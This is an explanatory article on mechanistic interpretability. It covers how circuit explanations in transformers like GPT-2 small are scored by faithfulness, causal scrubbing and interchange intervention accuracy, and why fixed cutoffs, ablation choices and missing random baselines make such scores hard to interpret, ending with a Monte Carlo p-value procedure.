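# Random baselines and rival hypotheses for judging whether a circuit explanation fits well enough

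## Circuits and the scores used to test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of this research consists of circuit explanations, in which a researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as completing one kind of sentence, and proposes that a small part of the network, the circuit, is responsible for it. Some researchers also propose a simple algorithm that the network carries out and an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) stands for which variable of the algorithm. Either proposal can be wrong, so researchers test it by changing activations and measuring the effect on the behaviour. The tests give a graded score, usually between 0 and 100 percent.

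### The model as a graph

Most circuit work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model predicts it is to come next. Between input and output, attention heads move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the information at each position separately. Each of these components reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it.

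Because components only add to the running total, one can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output. An edge runs from one node to another when the output of the first forms part of the input of the second. Since every component reads the running total, each node has edges to all the nodes downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) calls the remaining edges, with their nodes, the circuit's complement.

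### Indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The text "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. A simple algorithm solves it by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

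The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 attention heads, and its main groups match the steps of the algorithm. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two other groups matter a good deal for scoring. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the correct name, and backup name mover heads copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

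The circuit's 26 heads are 18 percent of the model's 144 heads. The paper gives a smaller figure, 1.1 percent, because it counts pairs of a head and a token position. Every test left the MLP layers intact, so none measured how the circuit performs without them.

Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and the model gets some of them wrong.

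### Ablation

A subgraph does not run by itself, because every component in it takes input from components outside it. The researcher has to replace that input with something else. Replacing an activation to remove its contribution is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the activation's average value as a constant, and zero is far from that average.

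Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies, so the choice of set matters. Every ordinary IOI prompt repeats a name, so averaging over such prompts would preserve the fact that a name is repeated, which is a large part of the answer. The team therefore averaged over prompts with three different names.

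Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input, either a random one from the dataset or a corrupted version of the prompt. For example, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The corrupted prompt also helps define the task, because the test isolates whatever differs between the two prompts.

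The case for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They argue that saying a component does not matter for a behaviour means that its activations carry no relevant information about the present input, not that the component could be deleted without harm. A value from another input has all the statistical properties of the values that later components normally receive and lacks only the link to the present input. Zeros and averages can push the model into states it never otherwise enters. Hanna and colleagues accept the argument against zeros but regard averages as a reasonable substitute in practice. The choice of replacement value can change a circuit's score considerably.

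### Running the circuit alone, and the model without it

With a corrupted partner for each prompt, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Start a run on the original prompt. At each component, from the first layer to the last, build the input by adding up the incoming edges. For an edge in the circuit, use the sender's output in the current run. For any other edge, use the output stored in step 1.
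3. At the end, compute the behaviour's metric, here Mary's logit minus John's.
4. Repeat over the dataset and average.

Written out, the input to a component v is

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

where z_u is the sender's current output, z'_u is its stored output, and i_uv is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. The current output is not the one the sender would give in an undisturbed run, because the sender may itself have received some corrupted input. If every edge is in the circuit, the procedure reduces to an ordinary run on the original prompt. If none is, it reproduces the corrupted run.

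To run the model without the circuit, the researcher reverses the assignment, so that circuit edges carry the stored values and all other edges carry the current ones. This tests whether the model needs the circuit for the behaviour, while the first procedure tests whether the circuit suffices for it. The two results can differ. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all the name mover heads at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over the copying.

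When a paper reports a score, it is worth checking which edges were kept in step 2. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit, rather than only the edges the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same circuits both ways and found that keeping all the outgoing edges raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

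### How researchers find circuits

Researchers find circuits by hand, by pruning or by gradient attribution. When working by hand, they start at the output and work backwards, replacing one head's direct contribution to a later component at a time and keeping the heads whose replacement changes the metric most. Researchers found the IOI circuit this way. Pruning methods start from the whole graph and either remove the edges whose ablation changes the output least or train a mask that switches off as many edges as possible while preserving the behaviour. Gradient attribution estimates the effect of ablating each edge by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the difference between the edge's corrupted and original activations. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all 32,491 edges together.

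Pruning and attribution both select for roughly the quantity that the test later measures, so part of a high score results from the search.

### Normalised faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Raw values of a metric mean little across tasks, since one task may use logits and another probabilities, so researchers put them on a common scale. The version that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for their benchmark of interpretability methods is

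$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{fully ablated model})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{fully ablated model})}$$

where m is the average metric. The score is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated and 1 if it matches the full model.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 2.9. The circuit has recovered 2.4 of a possible 3.0, or 80 percent. Now suppose the researcher drops two negative name mover heads from the circuit. These heads lower Mary's logit, so without them the difference rises, say to 4.1. The score becomes 3.6 divided by 3.0, or 120 percent. The circuit now has a larger logit difference than the model it is meant to explain, so it describes that model less well than a score of 100 percent would suggest. Scores can also be negative. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.2 gets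 minus 10 percent.

Omissions can also cancel out. If a circuit leaves out some heads that help and some that hurt, its score may be close to 100 percent by accident. Something like this seems to have happened with the IOI circuit. The full 26-head version fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which gives the well-known figure of 87 percent (a plain ratio, without subtracting the ablated model's score). A smaller version without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1, so the less complete circuit scores better on faithfulness.

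Mueller and colleagues observe that papers have used faithfulness both to find the parts that help performance and to find all the parts that affect it, and they propose a measure for each purpose. Both measures start from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1 percent of the edges up to all of them. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so it penalizes overshooting as much as falling short, and 0 is best. Shi and colleagues also use a distance, the average gap between the model's score and the circuit's on each example. In their paper a lower number means a more faithful circuit, which is easy to misread.

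### The share of loss recovered in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests more detailed proposals that also specify what each part of the circuit computes. Redwood Research illustras it with a network that takes in three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B does the same for the second number, component D reports whether either check succeeded, and component C is irrelevant. If this is right, the researcher can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. B's activation can't come from (8, 0, 4), because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's activation can come from any input.

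The algorithm makes all such permitted swaps at once. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each component that the hypothesis includes, it draws a random input that agrees with the original on the value the component supposedly represents, and then treats the components feeding into it in the same way. For components outside the hypothesis it draws any input at all. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. The measure of performance is usually the loss, a penalty that is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability:

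$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{shuffled}}} \times 100\%$$

The zero point, L_shuffled, is the model's loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels, so that each output is scored against the label of some other input. This is already a random baseline, corresponding to the hypothesis that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs.

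The shuffled-label baseline is also lenient, because a confident model scored against randomly paired labels has a higher loss than a predictor that gives every answer equal probability. In a yes-or-no task with equally many examples of each answer, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9997 has a loss of 0.0003. After the labels are shuffled, it is confidently wrong half the time and its loss is about 4.06. A predictor that always gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so it recovers 83 percent of the loss. Scrubbed models are not normally this uncertain, since their outputs come from the same confident network, so real scores are more informative than the example might suggest. Even so, the percentage of loss recovered does not measure the percentage of the model's behavior that a circuit explains.

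The first results show how much the score depends on how specific the hypothesis is. In a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances, with a loss of 0.0003, hypotheses that described how only some of the heads work scored 88 and 84 percent. The combined hypothesis, which was more specific and so allowed more swaps, scored 72 percent. The other test was on induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence the way it went the first time, in a two-layer model. The simple textbook account scored 35 percent, and a version with several extra pathways scored 86 percent. A vague hypothesis with a high score may well explain less about the mechanism than a precise one with a lower score.

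### Interchange intervention accuracy

The last score is for algorithms with an alignment map, and it counts successes instead of measuring a loss. Mueller and colleagues give the example of two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds as schoolchildren do, with a variable for the carried one, and the alignment map assigns that variable to certain features of the model's activations. The base input is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source input is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. In the algorithm, setting the carry to 0 while adding 17 and 25 gives 32 instead of 42. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network by running it on 17 + 25 with the mapped features set to their values on 30 + 47. The swap counts as a success if the network also outputs 32.

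Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successes over a set D of pairs of a base input b and a source input s:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{algorithm}_{\text{swap}}(b,s) = \text{network}_{\text{swap}}(b,s)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. An IIA of 100 percent means that the algorithm's output matched the network's after every swap tested. The researcher may pick the alignment map by hand or train it to maximise IIA. Training the map makes a high score easier to reach.

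The score also depends on the choice of pairs. If the source had been 38 + 46, the carry would have been 1 in both inputs and the algorithm would have predicted no change. Any features with no influence on the output would pass that test, so a dataset with many such pairs inflates the score.

IIA is not corrected for chance. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, in that both pairs match or neither does. With trained alignment maps, they reached an IIA of 100 percent in the first layer but about 50 percent in the third, which is what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no question. For the carried one, Mueller and colleagues' best result in the language model Llama-3.1 8B was 65 percent, but their task has many more possible answers,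 so 50 percent is not the right baseline for that score.

### Reading the number

The literature gives little guidance on how high a score is high enough. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that recover at least 85 percent of the model's performance with 1 to 2 percent of its edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers "a substantial fraction" of the model's performance. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents a general theory that covers all three kinds of score. The theory lets a researcher call an algorithm an approximate abstraction of a network once the score passes a cutoff, η, but it sets no value for η, on the grounds that the right measure of faithfulness depends on the situation.

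In a comment under the causal scrubbing post, one of its authors later wrote that it had been a substantial mistake to think the scores were easy to interpret: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." The author added that results around 95 percent would have made it tempting to call an explanation basically correct. That intuition depends on where the scale's zero is set, which was a choice, and it leaves open how high a score must be to support a claim about mechanism.

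## What a score of 80 or 90 percent does not tell you

### Where the round numbers come from

The two best-known circuit papers reported scores just short of 90 percent, and neither used the figure as a pass mark. Wang and colleagues treated the IOI circuit's 87 percent faithfulness score as one of three checks, and warned that faithfulness alone could not show an account to be complete. For example, a model might run two identical circuits in parallel and succeed if either one does. A researcher who found only one of them would get a perfect score but miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still agreed. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, compared with the full model's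 original logit difference of 3.56.

The other figure comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien's *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. They scored each completion by the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones. The full model averaged 81.7 percent and the circuit alone 72.7 percent, which the paper gives as 89.5 percent of the original. They also tried other circuits of similar size and location, an early and informal version of a random baseline. Performance was very low whenever the substitute broke the path from the input through the attention heads and MLPs to the output.

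Automated searches then used scores like these as stopping rules. Hanna and colleagues set their 85 percent target in 2024 for a search method. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80 percent of the model's performance. They argued that a threshold this high gave them confidence that they had captured most of the mechanisms involved, but conceded that nobody had a definitive way to check completeness.

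Later papers use different thresholds. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check it, accepts a circuit only if it scores between 99 and 101 percent. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85 percent and cites the 2024 paper for the procedure. *GKnow* (2026), which studies gender bias and factual gender, uses 80 percent. It also reports a case in which a circuit found for one task scored higher on a second task than the second task's own circuit.

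*D01 — Circuit Faithfulness*, a page in Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for validating circuits, treats recovery above 90 percent after restoring the circuit in a corrupted model as showing that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient. The page defines a circuit as necessary if ablating it reduces performance to chance. Restoring the circuit does not test that, because a second pathway elsewhere might do the same job, as in the example of the two parallel circuits. The page also sets bands for the average divergence between the output probabilities of circuit and model, with anything below 0.05 counting as highly faithful, and it allows either Kullback-Leibler (KL) or Jensen-Shannon divergence. For similar distributions, Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of KL divergence, so the same circuit could be "highly faithful" by Jensen-Shannon and "partially faithful" by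 KL.

### What a cutoff is good for

Fixed cutoffs take less compute than random baselines. Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits on four tasks at 154 stages of training, or 616 searches per model. Scoring a hundred random circuits for each search would have added more than 60,000 evaluations per model. A fixed cutoff also lets researchers compare two models by holding faithfulness constant and checking which model needs the larger circuit.

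The third advantage is that a level announced in advance is hard to adjust once the results are in. This protects less than it seems to if the researcher can still choose the ablation, the metric or the prompts afterwards. But it does make a proper statistical test possible, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works one out. The method treats the score as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and asks whether the true average exceeds a preset level. For scores between 0 and 1, the number of tests needed to estimate the average to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, is

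$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95 percent confidence, 738 tests give a margin of 5 percentage points and 4,612 give a margin of 2. With only 200 tests the margin is 9.6 points, so a measured 85 percent is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 75 to 95 percent. This bound is conservative, and Asiaee also gives tighter ones. The formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, beforehand. A researcher who checks the score as results come in and stops when it looks good needs wider margins, and the paper gives a separate procedure for that case.

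To keep scores between 0 and 1, the method counts a recovery of 120 percent as 100, which hides overshooting in circuit work. More importantly, the researcher chooses the preset level, so a certificate that fidelity exceeds 80 percent rules out bad luck in sampling but doesn't show that 80 percent is a good score.

### The same score over different floors

Whether a score of 80 or 90 percent is good depends on what a worthless explanation would score. Suppose we measure interchange intervention accuracy on 100 swaps. The proposed algorithm predicts that the answer will stay the same in 70 of them and change in the other 30. If the alignment map points to features with no influence on the output, every swap leaves the network's answer unchanged. Provided the network answered the original inputs correctly, this map scores 70 percent without locating any of the algorithm's variables in the network.

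A proposal that scores 80 percent on these swaps has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, which puts it one third of the way from doing nothing to perfect. This fraction is called the gain over the null. If only 20 of the 100 swaps should leave the answer unchanged, the same score gains 60 of a possible 80 points, or three quarters of the way, but a cutoff of 80 percent treats the two results alike.

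Even with the floor at 70, the total doesn't show which kind of swap an alignment map gets right. One map might get all 70 of the "no change" swaps right and 10 of the 30 that should change the answer. Another might get 60 of the 70 and 20 of the 30. Both score 80 percent, but the second map's features produce the predicted new answer two times out of three. They also change 10 answers that should have stayed the same. Reporting the two groups of swaps separately takes no extra work, and the swaps that should change the answer matter more for a claim about mechanism. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive ways of sampling input pairs can leave out crucial cases or include too few of them, and they built their benchmark's pairs to separate the variables under test.

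Normalised faithfulness already subtracts a baseline, the score of the fully ablated model, but a typical wrong circuit would not get that score. A random circuit of the same size passes some information through, which can raise or lower the metric.

### When the cutoff decides the result

Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026) shows how far a conclusion can depend on the level of faithfulness required. Elimadi investigated whether adversarial training makes a model's circuits smaller. In adversarial training, an attack perturbs the input to make prediction as hard as possible, and the model learns to predict well anyway. Elimadi trained GPT-2 small further on a billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. The two models did IOI almost equally well, with accuracies of 99.6 and 99.4 percent. Elimadi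 then ranked all 32,491 edges in each model by gradient attribution and recorded how many top-ranked edges a circuit needed to reach each of five levels of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Adversarial training appears to double the size of the circuit with a cutoff of 70 percent, make no difference at 80 or 85 percent, and shrink the circuit to an eighth of its size at 95 percent. Published work has used cutoffs at or near all of these levels except 70 percent.

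The underlying scores explain the reversal. At 1,000 edges, the standard model's circuit scores 87 percent and the adversarially trained model's scores 91. But the standard model's score then rises slowly, to 89 percent at 2,000 edges, 90 at 4,000 and 91 at 8,000. When the curve is this flat, a small change in the required score greatly changes the number of edges needed. Scores can also fall as edges are added. The adversarially trained model's circuit reaches 97 percent at 2,000 edges but drops to 92 at 4,000, so a circuit can meet a 95 percent cutoff and then fail it after gaining 2,000 edges.

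A tie at 1,000 edges in the table only means that both models cross the line somewhere between 512 and 1,000 edges, because Elimadi tested no sizes in between. The differences at 90 and 95 percent are larger than the spacing between tested sizes can explain, and they recurred in the three other adversarially trained models that met the study's entry criteria and in a pair trained on different text. Elimadi regards subgraphs below 85 percent as too unfaithful to count as circuits, which removes the result at 70 percent from the main claim. That convention is reasonable, but it is itself a cutoff. The study is informative because it reports five levels instead of one.

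The same circuits also show how much the meaning of a given score depends on the task. With 128 edges, the standard model's circuit for greater-than scores 88 percent, and its circuit for IOI scores 13 percent. A search that stops at 85 percent would need well under 1 percent of the edges for greater-than and several times as many for IOI, so reaching the cutoff on both would not mean that the two tasks are equally well explained.

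### The ablation behind the score

Each comparison so far has kept the ablation the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows what happens when it changes. The paper surveys seven earlier studies, finds that no two used the same method, and then rescores the published IOI circuit while varying one choice at a time. The circuit's original score of 87 percent came from mean ablation of whole components at particular token positions.

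- Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. With the token positions specified, which is the closest match to the circuit as its discoverers described it, the median came out well above 100 percent.
- Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every token position lowered the score.
- Computing the averages for mean ablation from more prompts raised it.

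The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 over 2.25, or 89 percent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to 138. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matched the model on average failed to match it on many individual prompts.

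They see the choice of ablation as part of defining the task and did not conclude that any one ablation is correct. Zero ablation destroys everything a component contributes, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must also include the components that supply this information. Mean ablation over similar prompts preserves it and tests only the choice between names. They showed the effect of this choice with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so resampling doesn't change what this edge contributes and the circuit can omit it. Under zero ablation, the circuit needs the edge. Three search algorithms had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly when the team compared their output with the correct circuit for resampling.

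Later work has mostly confirmed that scores are sensitive to the ablation method, sometimes drastically. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) selected circuits for completing Python documentation strings using resampling, then rescored them under mean ablation. Circuits in two models fell to an accuracy of 0.00, while one in a third model kept 0.92. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. One set of heads scored high when everything else was turned off, yet removing those heads did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy or the removal of other heads that interfere. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even the resampling part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.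 It uses mean ablation instead, arguing that this is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

Some results depend less on the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by how likely they are to be backups that take over when others fail, and scores the ranking on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. The paper's own method, which accounts for heads already removed, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four values tried. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a model and reruns its main experiments with means. Repeating an experiment with a second kind of ablation takes little extra work, and a result that holds under both deserves more trust.

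The choice of ablation can change how circuits rank as well as how high they score, so adjusting a cutoff for the ablation may not make it useful. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made pairs of equally large circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. They ranked each pair by faithfulness, and again by how often the circuit gave the right kind of answer on fresh prompts, always using resampling for this second ranking. On the greater-than task, the rankings conflicted in 4.4 percent of pairs when faithfulness was also measured with resampling. With zero ablation they conflicted in 53.4 percent, more than the 50 percent expected by chance, and the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 26 points worse on the fresh prompts.

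The second ranking itself depends on resampling, so part of the jump shows only that zero ablation and resampling disagree. The results where both rankings used resampling are therefore more worrying. Among circuits produced by four automated search methods, faithfulness ranked the worse of two candidates higher in 13 to 24 percent of pairs. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the unnatural inputs that the remaining components receive after ablation. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 of the persistent conflicts, 96 reversed.

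### Circuit size, and scoring the whole curve

The full model scores 100 percent by definition, so a score must eventually reach 100 percent as the circuit grows, but it can fall along the way. In *EAP-GP* (2025), which compares attribution methods, the oldest method's circuit for a gender-bias task scored 85 percent with 1.3 percent of the edges, 80 percent with 1.6 and 90 percent with 2.5. Larger circuits can also score poorly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports IOI circuits in GPT-2 that keep 5 percent of the edges and score between minus 85 and 40 percent on the task variants they were found for.

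Size matters most when a search adds edges until the circuit passes. *The Validation Gap* starts with the 100 highest-ranked edges and adds 20 at a time until the score is between 99 and 101 percent. If no smaller circuit passes, this kind of search can always pass by including nearly the whole model. Passing is therefore not evidence for the circuit, and the finding is how few edges it needed.

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests circuits at ten sizes instead of picking one size or one cutoff. The method under test ranks the edges, and the benchmark uses that ranking to build circuits with 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of all edges. It measures the faithfulness of each circuit, joins the ten points with straight lines, and computes the circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance (where 0 is best) from the resulting curve. If a circuit consists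 of whole components, the benchmark counts all their outgoing edges as part of it. Keeping every connection can inflate a score, but the circuit is at least counted as larger.

An area, like a single score, is hard to interpret on its own. Mueller and colleagues say they cannot predict the best and worst values for a realistic network. They therefore include a random baseline, in which each edge gets an importance drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and average the results over three draws. The baseline's circuit-model distance is between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the model and task.

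Random circuits do not score close to 1, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a ranking is so bad that faithfulness is 0 at every size up to 50 percent of the edges and reaches 1 only for the full model. Up to the halfway point, the distance from 1 is constant and contributes an area of about 0.5. Between 50 and 100 percent, the benchmark draws a straight line from 0 to 1, which contributes another 0.25. A ranking that finds nothing therefore scores 0.75, and a reader who assumed a scale from 0 to 1 would think it had come a quarter of the way to a perfect score of 0.

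Small circuits also have little weight in the total. A ranking with a faithfulness of 0 up to 5 percent of the edges and 1 from 10 percent onwards would have a distance of about 0.07. That is as good as many of the benchmark's better results, although the ranking fails at the sizes at which people usually look for circuits. Plotting size on a logarithmic scale, as Elimadi does, gives small circuits more weight but changes the range of the score again. The maximum area in that study is about 10.4, so the standard model's area of 0.87 does not mean 87 percent.

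The random baseline makes it possible to interpret the benchmark's scores, where lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best attribution methods score 0.03, clearly better than the 0.75 for random rankings. On the same task in Llama-3.1 8B, a method that traces similar vectors through the network without any ablation scores 0.83, which is worse than random (0.74). Attribution to whole components scores 0.69 on a set of school science questions in the same model, where random rankings average 0.74. That difference may not be meaningful, because an average of three draws does not show how much random rankings vary.

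## Choosing the null hypothesis and computing the test

With a hundred or a thousand random rankings instead of three, a researcher could count how many did at least as well as the attribution method's 0.69. The researcher could then use that count to estimate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the null hypothesis is true.

1. State the claim in one sentence. For example: these 1,000 edges reproduce the model's IOI behaviour because of which edges they are.
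2. Choose the null hypothesis that would make the claim uninteresting. Here it is that any 1,000 edges would do as well.
3. Fix the score, the ablation, the prompts and the significance level (usually 0.05) before looking at any null results.
4. Generate null cases and score each one exactly as the candidate was scored.
5. Count the null cases that score at least as well as the candidate and convert the count into a p-value.
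6. Report how far the candidate stands above a typical null case, along with the p-value.

The third step includes deciding what counts as a better score. A random circuit that overshoots to a faithfulness of 130 percent beats a candidate at 98 percent if higher is better, but not if the researcher scores each circuit by its distance from the full model.

In the fourth step, treating the candidate and the random circuits slightly differently can decide the result. For example, a candidate that keeps all the outgoing edges of its components will easily beat random circuits that keep only their own edges.

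### Matching the null to the claim

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Null cases | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| These edges matter, not their number | Any circuit of this size would score as well | Random circuits from the same model | Whether a different circuit would do equally well |
| Training produced this | An untrained network would give the same score | Randomised models, each put through the whole analysis | Whether the trained model uses this mechanism or another |
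| The method did not invent it | The method scores as well when there is nothing to find | Control tasks with arbitrary answers | Whether the explanation is right in its details |
| This explanation and not that one | The rival fits equally well | Rival explanations under the same test | Rivals that nobody has proposed |

The last row is slightly different because a named rival has one score rather than a distribution. The researcher compares the two explanations prompt by prompt, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

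*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in interpretability research, recommends that researchers report which null they used, because different nulls test different things. There are also choices within a row, such as which weights to randomise. Randomising all of a model's weights removes everything it learned in training. Keeping the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomising only the layers above them tests what the trained layers add to the information already in the embeddings.

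A result can easily pass a test against one null hypothesis and fail against the one relevant to its claim. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for attention heads behind moral judgments in 14 language models. They used pairs of prompts such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same text with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". For each head, they copied its output from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measured how much the answer changed. They selected ten heads in each model.

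On a separate benchmark of ethical scenarios, removing these ten heads reduced the models' difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 percent, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent. So the heads matter to the answer. But if they matter just as much to judgments about manners or prudence, calling them moral heads would be misleading. To test this, Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs of both kinds and measured the ten heads' share of the total effect of all heads on each kind. The share on moral pairs divided by the share on the other pairs was 1.00, with a 97.5 percent confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07.

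An earlier comparison in the same project had gone badly wrong because its control pairs differed from the moral prompts in three ways at once: they concerned neutral matters such as the weather, ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own lists of answer words. Against these controls, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had a significantly larger effect on moral prompts, even after correction for the number of heads, which does not address the mismatch. So many heads were significant because nearly all effects were larger on the moral prompts, by a factor of 2.25 on average. When the team used non-moral judgments with the same wording and answer words, the factor fell to 1.03.

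Each null circuit also needs to be the same size as the candidate it is compared with. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran thousands of defensible circuit analyses of IOI in GPT-2 small and turned each circuit into a short standard statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Pooled over all sizes, the statements differed for 73 percent of pairs of real circuits and 68 percent of pairs of random ones, so the real circuits seemed less stable than chance. With size held fixed, the real circuits were more stable, with 27 percent of pairs differing, compared with 42 percent for random circuits. A random draw of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP layers, so all large random circuits had the same statement, which lowered the pooled percentage for random circuits.

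### The Monte Carlo p-value

Suppose a researcher has one candidate score and B null scores. If the null hypothesis is true, the candidate is just another draw from the reference distribution. It is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to B + 1, and the probability that it ranks k-th or better is k/(B + 1). If b null cases score at least as high as the candidate, the candidate's rank is b + 1, so

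$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

For example, if 3 of 100 random circuits match or beat the candidate, p is 4/101, or 0.040. Ties count against the candidate, which can only make the test stricter. When lower scores are better, b is the number of null scores at or below the candidate's score.

Leaving out the added 1 makes the test reject true null hypotheses too often, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. This happens even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the share of the null distribution at or above the candidate. If B = 20 and the null is true, the candidate has a 1/21 chance of ranking first and the same chance of ranking second. The ratio b/B is 0 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects in both, or 9.5 percent of the time. With the added 1, second place gives a p-value of 0.095, so the test rejects only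 when the candidate ranks first, which happens 4.8 percent of the time.

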